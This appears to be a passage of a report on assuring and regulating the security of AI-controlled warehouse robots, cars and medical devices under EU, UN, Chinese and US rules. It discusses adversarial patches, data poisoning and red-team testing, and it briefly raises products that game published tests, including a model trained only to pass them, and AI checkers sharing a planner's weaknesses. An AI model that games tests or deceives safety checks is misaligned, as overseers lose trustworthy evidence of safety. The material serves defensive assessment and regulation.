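Choosing what to certify is harder for a maker that retrains its AI model every quarter, because products sold under an EUCC certificate must be identical to the one the laboratory examined. The certification body decides whether a change is minor or major. The simplest solution is to leave the model outside the certificate, but then the certificate doesn't cover the part of the robot most likely to mistake a person for empty floor. None of the three schemes sets a standard test for that mistake. A certified security chip also can't protect the robot if its maker leaves the debug port next to the chip open.

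### An assurance case for the warehouse robot

An assurance case connects test results to the safety of the whole machine. It consists of a claim, an argument for why the claim follows from simpler ones, and evidence for each of the simpler claims. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that someone who controls the AI computer can't make the robot drive into a person its safety sensors can detect.

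The argument is that every motor command passes through the safety controller, which allows only movements that leave room to stop. The main claim therefore holds if three supporting claims are true:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller always leaves enough room to stop | 300 full-speed runs with hostile commands, including heavy loads and wet floors | Contact with the dummy |
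| The AI computer can't change or bypass the controller | A wiring review, and a penetration test that starts with full control of the AI computer | A changed speed limit, or a command that reaches the motors directly |
| One false reading can't hide a person | Runs in which testers falsify each safety sensor in turn | A robot that keeps driving towards the dummy |

The case also has to state its assumptions, which here are that nobody falsifies both sensors in a pair and that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s. It doesn't cover someone who steps out from behind a shelf, so a customer whose site has many blind corners would know to ask for mirrors or a lower speed limit.

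Critics object that safety cases can become paperwork, written to get a product approved. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

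Audits can have the same problem. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) examines ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organization manages its AI, by auditing an invented fleet of autonomous vehicles on paper. The fleet met 89.9% of the requirements checked, but only 34.3% of the passing entries reached the paper's "high assurance" category. Both the fleet and the scoring were invented for the paper, so the result illustrates how far meeting requirements can differ from high assurance but doesn't measure any real company.

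Defenders of assurance cases can reply that a checklist's assumptions are even harder to see. Surve and colleagues also examined a 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over with her still underneath. A checklist might include "moves out of traffic after a collision", and this car would have passed. In an assurance case, the developers would have to explain how the car determines that moving is safe, which might have led a reviewer to ask how it detects where the pedestrian is.

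This works only if someone tries to prove the safety case wrong. The maker could pay an independent reviewer to look for flaws in the argument, and require every supporting claim to be listed with a result that would disprove it, as in the table. After each software release, the maker should also treat any evidence the release affects as invalid until someone repeats the test.

### Choosing testers and using AI to search for flaws

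A failed attack is evidence only if the attacker was competent. Before a laboratory can evaluate products for EUCC's "high" level, a national authority has to interview its staff and review at least one trial evaluation. The authority also checks that the staff can test whether a product resists skilled attackers.

No equivalent approval seems to exist for testers who attack robots' AI models. The maker can check the testers itself by planting ten known flaws in a test robot without telling them where the flaws are. If they find only four, their failure to find any other flaws is weak evidence that none exist. The planted flaws should exist only in that robot, and the maker should destroy the robot's software afterwards.

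Attackers already use AI tools to search for weaknesses, so a robot tested without such tools may face harder attacks in use than it did in testing. An AI agent can examine all of the robot's code before every release, which few makers could afford to pay people to do.

The agent should work on an isolated copy of the software, with no connection to robots in service. An engineer has to confirm its findings, because agents also report flaws that don't exist. When the agent finds nothing, the result soon goes out of date, since a newer model may find what this one missed. If an AI model wrote some of the code, a different one should examine it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* warns that a robot's planner and the AI that checks its plans may share a weakness if they come from the same model family. The same could be true of the models that write and test the code.

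### Secret and published tests

If an authority publishes its tests, makers can prepare for them, other laboratories can repeat them, and a maker that fails can challenge the result. But a maker can also design a product only to pass the test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and fully controlled emissions only during it, as US regulators revealed in 2015. Similarly, a maker could train a robot's model to resist the adversarial patches in a published test, and the model could still fail on others.

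Keeping everything secret would prevent this, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the test was fair or any good. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the attacker's permitted access and what counts as a failure, but keep the patches and their positions secret until the test is over. The authority would then need new patches for the next robot.

### Signs of a weak test report

Suppose a report's main finding is that the robot "resisted 98% of attacks". Anyone relying on it should check for several problems:

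- The number of attempts is missing. One success in 50 attempts and 60 in 3,000 both give 98%, but the smaller test leaves much more uncertainty.
- The attacker's access, time and budget are missing. The testers may have had one afternoon and no information about the defences.
- There are no results for ordinary work. A robot that never moves resists every attack, so the report should include completed jobs, false stops and delays.
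- Simulated and physical results are combined. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends keeping them separate, because short simulations can hide problems such as worn sensors and slow reactions.
- The versions of the hardware, software and AI model are missing, so nobody can tell whether the results apply to the robot on sale.

A report with no failures should also raise questions, because the testers may have stopped too early. They can keep using larger patches, stronger lasers or more access until a protection fails, and the maker needs to know at what point that happens.

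## What European product law requires

Even with good test results, a maker can sell the warehouse robot in the European Union only after showing that it meets the law. Three laws matter most. The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products, the Machinery Regulation covers machines, and the AI Act covers AI systems. Vehicles, medical devices and aircraft have their own rules.

All three laws work in much the same way. Each sets general requirements, and the maker carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets them. The maker can do this alone for some products, but others require a notified body, an outside organization that a government has authorized for the job. The maker then puts the CE marking on the product.

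Most of the technical detail comes from harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows one, the law presumes that its product meets the requirements the standard covers.

### Reporting attacks since September 2026

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to almost any hardware or software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The fleet server counts as part of the robot because the maker designed it and the robot can't do its job without it, so a weak login page on the server is a flaw in the product. The maker's office network doesn't count, so a badly protected employee email account isn't a product flaw, even if an attacker uses it to steal the server password.

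Most of the act's duties begin in December 2027, but makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used it without the system owner's permission. Severe incidents include someone putting malicious code into the maker's update channel.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page sets out the reporting deadlines. If the maker discovers at 9:00 on a Monday that somebody has used a stolen password to control robots through the fleet server, that would probably count as a severe incident. The maker would then have to send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday, and a final report within a month of that notification. If the attacker had instead exploited a flaw in the robot's software, the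 final report would be due 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure became available.

The maker sends each report once, through a single online platform, to a national incident response team and ENISA. It also has to tell affected customers how to protect themselves. Micro and small enterprises can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report.

Flaws that researchers find in good faith don't trigger the duty to report. The published Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots would not have required a report until someone exploited them maliciously. A printed patch is harder to classify. The act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to include a model's susceptibility to a pattern. But a maker might not recognize a poster on a shelf as an attack, and the 24-hour reporting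 deadline starts running only when the maker becomes aware of one.

The duty to report attacks also covers robots already in service, as the title of Morrison & Foerster's *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026) suggests. The maker of a robot sold in 2022 must report an attack on it but doesn't have to redesign the robot to meet the rest of the act.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

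The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The directive requires control systems to withstand outside influences but doesn't mention deliberate attacks, which the regulation addresses in two sections of its Annex III.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires that connecting another device to the machine not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. For the warehouse robot, the signed speed limit, secure boot and the log of loaded programs would meet much of this section.

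Where the circumstances and risks make it appropriate, Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must also keep a record of safety software versions and interventions for five years.

This wording suits the printed patch unusually well because it focuses on the hazard rather than on access to a computer. If the patch makes the AI model overlook a person, the maker could satisfy the rule with a safety controller that still stops the robot, without having to prove that the model resists every pattern.

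The regulation also helps when the warehouse manager bypasses the speed limit to move more goods. The manager is hardly a "third party". The Cyber Resilience Act protects programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", and the manager may be that user. Section 1.1.9 requires evidence of both legitimate and illegitimate interventions, so an investigator should at least be able to find out that somebody changed the limit.

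Most makers can assess their own machines, but the regulation requires a notified body to assess some types. These include machines with "self-evolving" behaviour that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting people in order to stop. The warehouse robot's safety controller uses fixed rules and no machine learning, so the maker can probably assess the robot itself. If the robot used a camera model to determine when to stop for people, the maker might need a notified body. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that changes only when the maker updates it, as this robot's does.

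Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements may help the maker comply with both sections, but it doesn't automatically count as compliance with them. The maker has to demonstrate the overlap, for instance by applying a standard that covers both laws.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires from December 2027

From 11 December 2027, the maker has to base the robot's design on a documented cybersecurity risk assessment, which could start from the threat analysis. The act also lists properties the robot must have where they apply. If the maker decides one doesn't apply, it has to explain why in the technical documentation.

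| Requirement | What it could mean for the robot |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold | Check every component against published flaws |
| Secure settings by default | No shared factory password, and ROS 2 security switched on |
| Protection from unauthorised access | A locked debug port and a second login check |
| Integrity of data, commands, programs and settings | Secure boot, signed weights and authenticated messages |
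| Essential functions available after an incident | Recovery software and a reduced mode |
| A limited attack surface | No web browser or customer programs on the AI computer |
| Reduced impact of an incident | Different secret keys in each robot, and a safety controller |
| Records of relevant activity | Logs of access and changes to software |

Automatic security updates are the default for consumer products, but the act allows exceptions in industrial settings where they could interfere with operations. Installing the robot's updates only in its dock should therefore be acceptable, provided the maker releases fixes without delay.

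The maker must also keep a list of the robot's software components, test the robot's security regularly, repair vulnerabilities and publish information about those it has repaired. It needs a policy for receiving reports from outside researchers. Security updates must be free, unless a business customer agrees to different terms for a tailor-made product.

These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or longer if people can expect to use the product for longer. A maker that promises ten years of service therefore can't end support after five. When it sells the robot, it has to state the month and year in which support ends. Each security update has to stay available for at least ten years.

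If the maker closes down, it must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. The act encourages makers to consider releasing source code when support ends, but doesn't require them to hand over the key that signs updates. A customer who wants a successor to the maker to be able to repair the robot still needs the contract described earlier.

The act applies to each robot individually, depending on when its maker first places it on the market. Two identical robots sold in the EU on 10 and 12 December 2027 would therefore have different legal requirements. The earlier one would have to comply only if somebody substantially modified it later. A security fix normally wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but new software that lets the robot work among the public might.

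Authorities can fine a company that breaches the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who assesses the robot and its security chips

The Cyber Resilience Act puts some products into stricter classes because other products depend on them for security, or because an attack on them could do widespread harm. The robot itself isn't in any of these classes, and using a component that is doesn't change this. Its maker can therefore assess the complete robot alone. The suppliers of some components face stricter rules:

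| Product sold separately | Class | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete warehouse robot | Ordinary | Its maker |
| Processor with security functions, operating system or wireless interface | Important, class I | Its maker if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body |
| Tamper-resistant microcontroller, or hypervisor that runs several operating systems | Important, class II | A notified body, or a certification body under an EU scheme |
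| Secure element, such as a chip that guards the identity key | Critical | A certification body if the Commission makes a certificate compulsory, otherwise as for class II |

For class I, the maker can also avoid a notified body by using an EU certificate of at least "substantial" level or common specifications, which the Commission may adopt if no suitable standards are available. The Commission's technical descriptions determine a chip's class. The robot's maker should ask the chip supplier for its declaration of conformity and ask which attacks the assessment covered.

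Oddly, a baby monitor or a toy that talks to children over the internet is classed as an important product, while a 300 kg warehouse robot that drives among workers is classed as an ordinary one. This makes more sense if the classes are meant to protect networks and users' data, and the Machinery Regulation covers injuries. But the robot may not need a notified body under that regulation either, so it could go on sale without an outside organization examining the complete machine.

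The act excludes medical devices, most road vehicles and certified aviation products because other EU laws cover them. It also excludes marine equipment and products made exclusively for defence or national security.

Identical spare parts are exempt too. The maker doesn't have to redesign a ten-year-old circuit board just to repair a robot, but the replacement board can legally have the same hardware weakness as the original. For example, if the original board's processor can't check post-quantum signatures, the processor on an identical replacement can't either.

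### What Article 15 of the AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the AI Act names adversarial examples (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 15*), but the Cyber Resilience Act's list of requirements and the Machinery Regulation do not. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some AI used for safety in regulated products. It no longer applies directly to AI in machinery, but the Commission has to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

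Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Its fourth paragraph requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Its fifth requires measures against attempts by unauthorised third parties to change how the system behaves. These measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples.

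Makers of the warehouse robot could reasonably interpret "appropriate" in many ways. One might train its model against adversarial patches and add a LiDAR check, while another might do nothing because only employees can enter the warehouse. The article sets no maximum attack success rate, patch size or number of tests to settle which is right.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but it doesn't require the provider to state how the system performs under attack. A buyer could therefore learn that a model recognizes people correctly 99% of the time without learning that a printed pattern reduces this to 10%.

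Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare Article 15 of the act with research on machine learning. They match its fourth paragraph to robustness against accidental changes and its fifth to robustness against an adversary. They find it ambiguous in several ways. The act regulates whole AI systems, whereas researchers mostly measure individual models. It also requires a system to perform "consistently" without specifying how much variation is acceptable or how to measure the required levels.

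Accuracy and robustness can conflict, as they did in the ImageNet results described earlier. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of both but doesn't specify how much accuracy a maker may give up in exchange for robustness.

The wording is vague because one article has to cover both recruitment software and medical devices. A fixed limit on patch size would be meaningless for a program that reads job applications, and a limit set in 2024 might be out of date by now. The law leaves the details to standards, so the vague wording does the most harm while those standards are missing.

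### Does the Cyber Resilience Act leave a gap for adversarial examples?

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats a high-risk AI system that meets the act's requirements as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. A maker whose product falls under both laws therefore does not have to prove its cybersecurity twice. The maker still has to meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

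The same weakness could fall under two legal duties. If the stripes on an ordinary delivery box happen to make a model overlook a person, the error is accidental and concerns robustness, which Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover. If an attacker prints the same stripes deliberately, they become an adversarial example, which Article 15 of the AI Act puts under cybersecurity. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act may then be enough to meet the cybersecurity duty.

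But that act's requirements suit ordinary hacking better than attacks with printed patterns. Someone who puts up a poster doesn't gain unauthorised access, and the camera records the poster accurately, so it is hard to say that anyone has manipulated the data. Electromagnetic interference in the camera cable would be different, because it alters the image on its way to the computer. A maker might therefore try to satisfy every listed requirement without considering printed patterns.

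Under *Recital 77* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk), the risk assessment should consider attempts to alter an AI system's behaviour, "including AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". The Cyber Resilience Act has a nearly identical recital. Recitals explain the purpose of a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties by themselves.

Article 12 also makes it a binding condition that the maker's declaration of conformity demonstrate the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires. A maker that ignored patches completely would have trouble meeting this condition, so the law doesn't seem to leave them entirely uncovered. However, the required level is only "appropriate". A maker could mention patches in its risk assessment, judge the risk to be low and test nothing, and an inspector would have no agreed figure to show that this was wrong.

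The ban on selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities might be stricter. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Read literally, this could prohibit any robot whose AI vision model is known to fail when a published adversarial patch is in view, which might be most robots with vision models. A more workable reading would consider the whole robot. If the safety controller reliably stops the robot in front of a person, an attacker can't use the patch to run that person over. But the patch might still stop the robot from working, and it is unclear whether that alone makes the vulnerability exploitable.

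Article 12 lets a maker satisfy Article 15, but Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The warehouse robot's maker therefore seems unable to rely on Article 12 unless the new machinery requirements contain a similar rule. The recitals may also be less useful, because they mention adversarial attacks in explaining how a maker qualifies under Article 12. For now, the better legal basis for requiring protection against a patch is the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts that lead to a hazard.

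### How the Digital Omnibus changed the rules for robots

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. It postponed the requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

The AI Act lists other product laws in two sections of its Annex I. The act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply through the product's own law. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

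The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must also give a consistent level of protection.

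Under the text published in the EU's Official Journal, the Commission must adopt delegated acts to reduce overlaps between the AI Act and other product laws by 2 August 2027. These acts concern products that remain in Section A. The delegated acts on machinery "shall apply by 2 August 2028". SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the same dates, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for using the new power to reduce overlaps.

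The Commission has to finish the machinery acts earlier than that, because the European Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by another two. It would have to send them the text by about 2 June 2028, or by early April to allow for an extension. If the Commission used all the time available, the robot's maker would have the final requirements only a few months before they applied, which is very little time to change a robot's sensors or chips.

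Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that lawmakers gave in to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and left a regulatory gap. The criticism is partly fair, because nobody yet knows what the machinery requirements will contain. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that existing health and safety requirements still apply to machines with AI. Requirements for AI in other regulated products don't apply until August 2028 either, so machinery will fall behind only if the delegated acts are late or weak.

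Even then, the new requirements may not cover the warehouse robot's AI model. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Under the Digital Omnibus, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or that endangers people or property if it fails. A model that steers a 300 kg robot might well endanger people if it fails, although the maker could argue that the safety controller prevents the danger. Either way, the model isn't high-risk if the robot doesn't need a third-party assessment.

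This gives makers a good incentive to keep safety functions in a simple device that engineers can verify. It also means the robot might never have to meet the AI-specific rules on poisoned data and adversarial examples. A poisoned model could still leave loads in front of emergency exits without breaking any of the controller's rules, and only the general duties in the other two laws would require the maker to prevent this.

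### Which standards are ready

No harmonised standard yet gives a robot maker a presumption that its AI model is secure enough. The closest candidate is prEN 18282, a draft standard on cybersecurity for AI. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) lists it as open for public consultation until 30 July 2026. A related draft on risk management had the same deadline, and one on computer vision had finished its consultation and was awaiting a new vote.

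After the consultation, the drafters must address the comments and the national standards bodies must approve the text. The Commission then decides whether to publish a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. Manufacturers can already read the draft, but following the standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only once that reference is published. The omnibus lets machine manufacturers use AI Act standards for the new machinery requirements until the Machinery Regulation has its own standards.

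The relevant draft standard for protection against corruption is prEN 50742. Its levels, described earlier, start from the danger to people, so it suits the warehouse robot better than a standard written for office computers. It was still a draft when *Converging Safety and Security* described it in 2026, which is late for a regulation that applies from January 2027. Makers can use parts of IEC 62443 in the meantime, but they must themselves explain how this meets sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1.

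The European standards organization ETSI has already published EN 304 223, which sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to end of life, including training data and updates. However, a European standard isn't automatically a harmonised one. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the AI Act's standards, and EN 304 223 doesn't appear to create a presumption of conformity under any of the three laws. It is still useful as a checklist and in contracts with suppliers of AI models.

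The Cyber Resilience Act also relies on harmonised standards. Their absence affects the supplier of a class I processor more than the robot's maker. The maker can assess an ordinary product without them, but the supplier has to go to a notified body if suitable standards, specifications and certificates don't exist. EU governments are supposed to try to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, a year before the main duties begin. If there are too few, the robot could be delayed while one of its chips waits for an assessment.

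### The robot's timetable

The dates below assume that the maker sells the same model throughout and promises ten years of service for each robot.

| Date | Law | What changes for the maker |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus | AI requirements for machines will come through the Machinery Regulation |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | It has to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, including those affecting older robots |
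| 11 December 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Its chip suppliers should have enough notified bodies to choose from |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New robots need protection against corruption and foreseeable malicious attempts |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | New robots have to meet the full security requirements, with support for their expected life |
| About April to June 2028 | Machinery Regulation | Latest time for the Commission to send the AI requirements to Parliament and the Council |
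| 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation | AI requirements apply if the robot's AI is high-risk |
| December 2037 | Cyber Resilience Act | Support can end for robots sold in December 2027 |

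## What the rules for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft require

If the warehouse robot's maker put the same camera model into a car, vehicle law would apply instead of the Cyber Resilience Act. Most laws for vehicles, medical devices and aircraft require an outside body to examine the product's security before it can be sold. The main exception is cars sold in the United States. The maker can probably avoid such an examination for the robot.

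### Type approval for cars

UN Regulation 155 covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new models in Great Britain since June 2026. Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, so the manufacturer has to pass security requirements on to its suppliers.

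UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a vehicle manufacturer to first obtain a certificate, valid for at most three years, for its cyber security management system. The system consists of the processes for finding, treating and monitoring risks, from development until the last vehicle of a model leaves the road. For each model, the manufacturer must then carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protections. The approval authority or a laboratory it appoints checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated as high.

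The authority has to refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped a listed threat, left a known risk without proportionate protection or did not test enough. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. If the protections no longer work, the authority can demand a remedy and eventually withdraw the certificate or the approval.

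An annex lists the threats that every assessment has to cover. They include insiders abusing server access, forged updates, leftover debug ports and false satellite signals, but not adversarial examples or poisoned training data. The closest entry is tampering with the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The listed remedy is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not stop an attacker from putting a sticker on a stop sign to mislead a vehicle's camera.

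The manufacturer still can't ignore the sticker, because it must consider "any other relevant risk" and find another remedy if the listed one isn't sufficient. For falsified driving data, the annex suggests comparing several sources, as the warehouse robot does with its camera and LiDAR. But the manufacturer rates the risk, and if it rates stickers as low risk, the authority may never test one.

The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), in which EU governments coordinate on cybersecurity, examined what could happen if a government put pressure on a car maker's supplier. The supplier could hide malicious functions in its parts or use its existing access to deliver them later in an ordinary update. The group concluded that type approval, which was created mainly for traffic safety, doesn't sufficiently reduce this risk.

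Negotiators are still revising Regulation 155, but apparently not to add AI. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows UN vehicle rules, lists the working party's topics for September 2026 as vehicles built in several stages, approval arrangements, separate approval of components, and software identification. It also reports that three years earlier a representative of the car makers' international association told the working party that "poisoned data" was a major issue. In a May 2026 document on the site, Germany asked who would keep vehicles safe after their manufacturer closed down. Unlike ordinary car buyers, buyers of the warehouse robot can deal with that problem in a contract.

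### Updates and retrained models

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer needs a second certificate, for its update process, and must check before each release whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended before releasing the update. The vehicle must have enough power to finish an update, and if the update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or a safe state. These precautions are nearly the same as the warehouse robot's two firmware slots and its rule about updating only in the dock.

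The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so new model weights should count as software. A car maker that retrains its vision model therefore has to consider how the change affects approved functions such as automatic braking. But the regulation doesn't set a test for whether the new model is easier to deceive than the old one.

Industry standards divide the problem in a similar way. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers harm from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in road-vehicle AI, but doesn't list deliberate attack. Critical Software's *The safety and security standard landscape concerning ADAS and ADS* lists it alongside ISO/SAE 21434, the security standard behind the threat analysis. A sticker put on a stop sign to hide it falls under ISO/PAS 8800 because it exploits an inadequate output, and under ISO/SAE 21434 because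 it is deliberate. If separate teams apply the two standards, each may assume that the other is testing stickers. ISO/PAS 8800's requirements for managing training data could still help a maker find poisoned recordings.

### China's standard and the new UN rules on automated driving

China's GB 44495-2024 has applied to new vehicle models since 1 January 2026, and from January 2028 it will also apply to models approved earlier. Like Regulation 155, it requires a security management system. It also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data, so every laboratory checks in much the same way whether a car rejects a forged update. Attacks that deceive AI models don't fit well into any of these four groups.

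Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 cars, in which a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 cars, which within set conditions don't need anyone to take over. These standards will build on rules for automated driving that governments adopted at the United Nations on 24 June 2026.

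Governments adopted the UN rules under two agreements, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Members of the 1958 agreement accept vehicles approved by any other member. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, leaves each country to put the rules into its own law and doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object by the end of January 2027. This seems unlikely, since the countries that voted in June were unanimous.

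Under these rules, a manufacturer must present a safety case (an assurance case like the warehouse robot's), run an audited safety management system, combine simulation with track and road tests, and monitor its vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the rules are consistent with Regulations 155 and 156 on cybersecurity. A threat missing from the annex to Regulation 155 may therefore get little attention under these rules too.

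The general safety requirement might fill this gap. Gardner (2026) explains in *UN automated driving regulation* that an automated driving system has to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A few stickers on a stop sign don't confuse a careful driver, so a car that runs the sign because of them has arguably failed the requirement, whoever put the stickers there. But this is difficult to prove. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objects that nobody has defined this driver's performance or how a manufacturer would show that its system matches it.

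Guidance on interpreting the rules could settle such questions, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adopting that guidance, about two months after the regulation takes effect. One draft change would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-related control unit, not just cases where an attacker has compromised one (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). This may matter for stickers, which deceive a car without compromising any of its computers.

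### The United States checks cars after the sale

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles. NCC Group (2025), a security company, points out that no authority has to check the vehicles before sale. If the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later suspects a problem, it can test vehicles and order a recall.

Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective and measurable, so that a manufacturer can determine for itself whether a car passes. None of them seems to cover cybersecurity yet. In its 2022 best practices, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras and inputs that trigger false detections in machine learning. This guidance is more explicit than anything in Regulation 155, but it is voluntary.

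This system also makes the new UN rules hard to adopt. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the draft could enter US law only through the country's own rule-making, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that requirements for a manufacturer's internal processes don't guarantee any minimum level of safety. The objection is fair because a company can run an excellent process and still build a car that misses stop signs. But there is no agreed test for resistance to adversarial examples, so a country that accepts only objective tests can't require it yet. The UN approach can at least require the manufacturer to explain what it did.

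The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA wants to renew its incident reporting for automated and driver-assistance systems for three years, with fewer requirements. A crash caused by a sticker on a road sign would probably look like any other perception failure in these reports unless someone photographed the sign afterward.

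The Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, published in January 2025, bans passenger cars whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with specified links to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Manufacturers must declare that they comply, and violations can lead to civil or criminal penalties.

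This rule addresses the NIS Cooperation Group's concern about hostile suppliers, but it doesn't cover how secure the software is. A vision model from a permitted supplier could fail every patch test and still be legal, and criminals could still break into that supplier's update server.

### Medical devices

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has set security requirements for "cyber devices". The American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) describes these as devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks compliance when a maker applies for permission to sell the device.

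The maker must have a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the sale, including those that outside researchers report. Its processes must give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also supply patches, and how urgently depends on the danger. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes cyber device select updates guidance*, the maker can fix a "known unacceptable vulnerability" in a regular update because the risk is still under control, but it must patch as soon as possible any critical vulnerability that could cause uncontrolled risk.

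Finally, the maker must provide a software bill of materials, a list of every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software component in the device. When someone publishes a flaw in a widely used library, the maker can search its lists and find within minutes which pumps use that library. The law doesn't require a similar list of training data, so the bill of materials wouldn't show whether an AI model was trained on data from a poisoned source.

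The FDA's latest guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), replaced a version from June 2025. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes, mainly to match its new quality rules. The guidance recommends that submissions include items such as a threat model and test results. The guidance isn't binding, but section 524B is. Since October 2023, the FDA has been prepared to refuse a submission that lacks the required security information. There seem to be no public figures on how often it has done so.

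The most relevant text for AI models is a different FDA guidance, drafted in January 2025, on software that uses AI. It lists data poisoning and inputs designed to deceive a model among the threats a maker should address. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA, FDA Call for Integrated Security Measures for Trustworthy Hardware*, Jessica Wilkerson, a cybersecurity adviser at the FDA, also stresses that the data fed to a device must be secure.

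### Retraining a medical AI model

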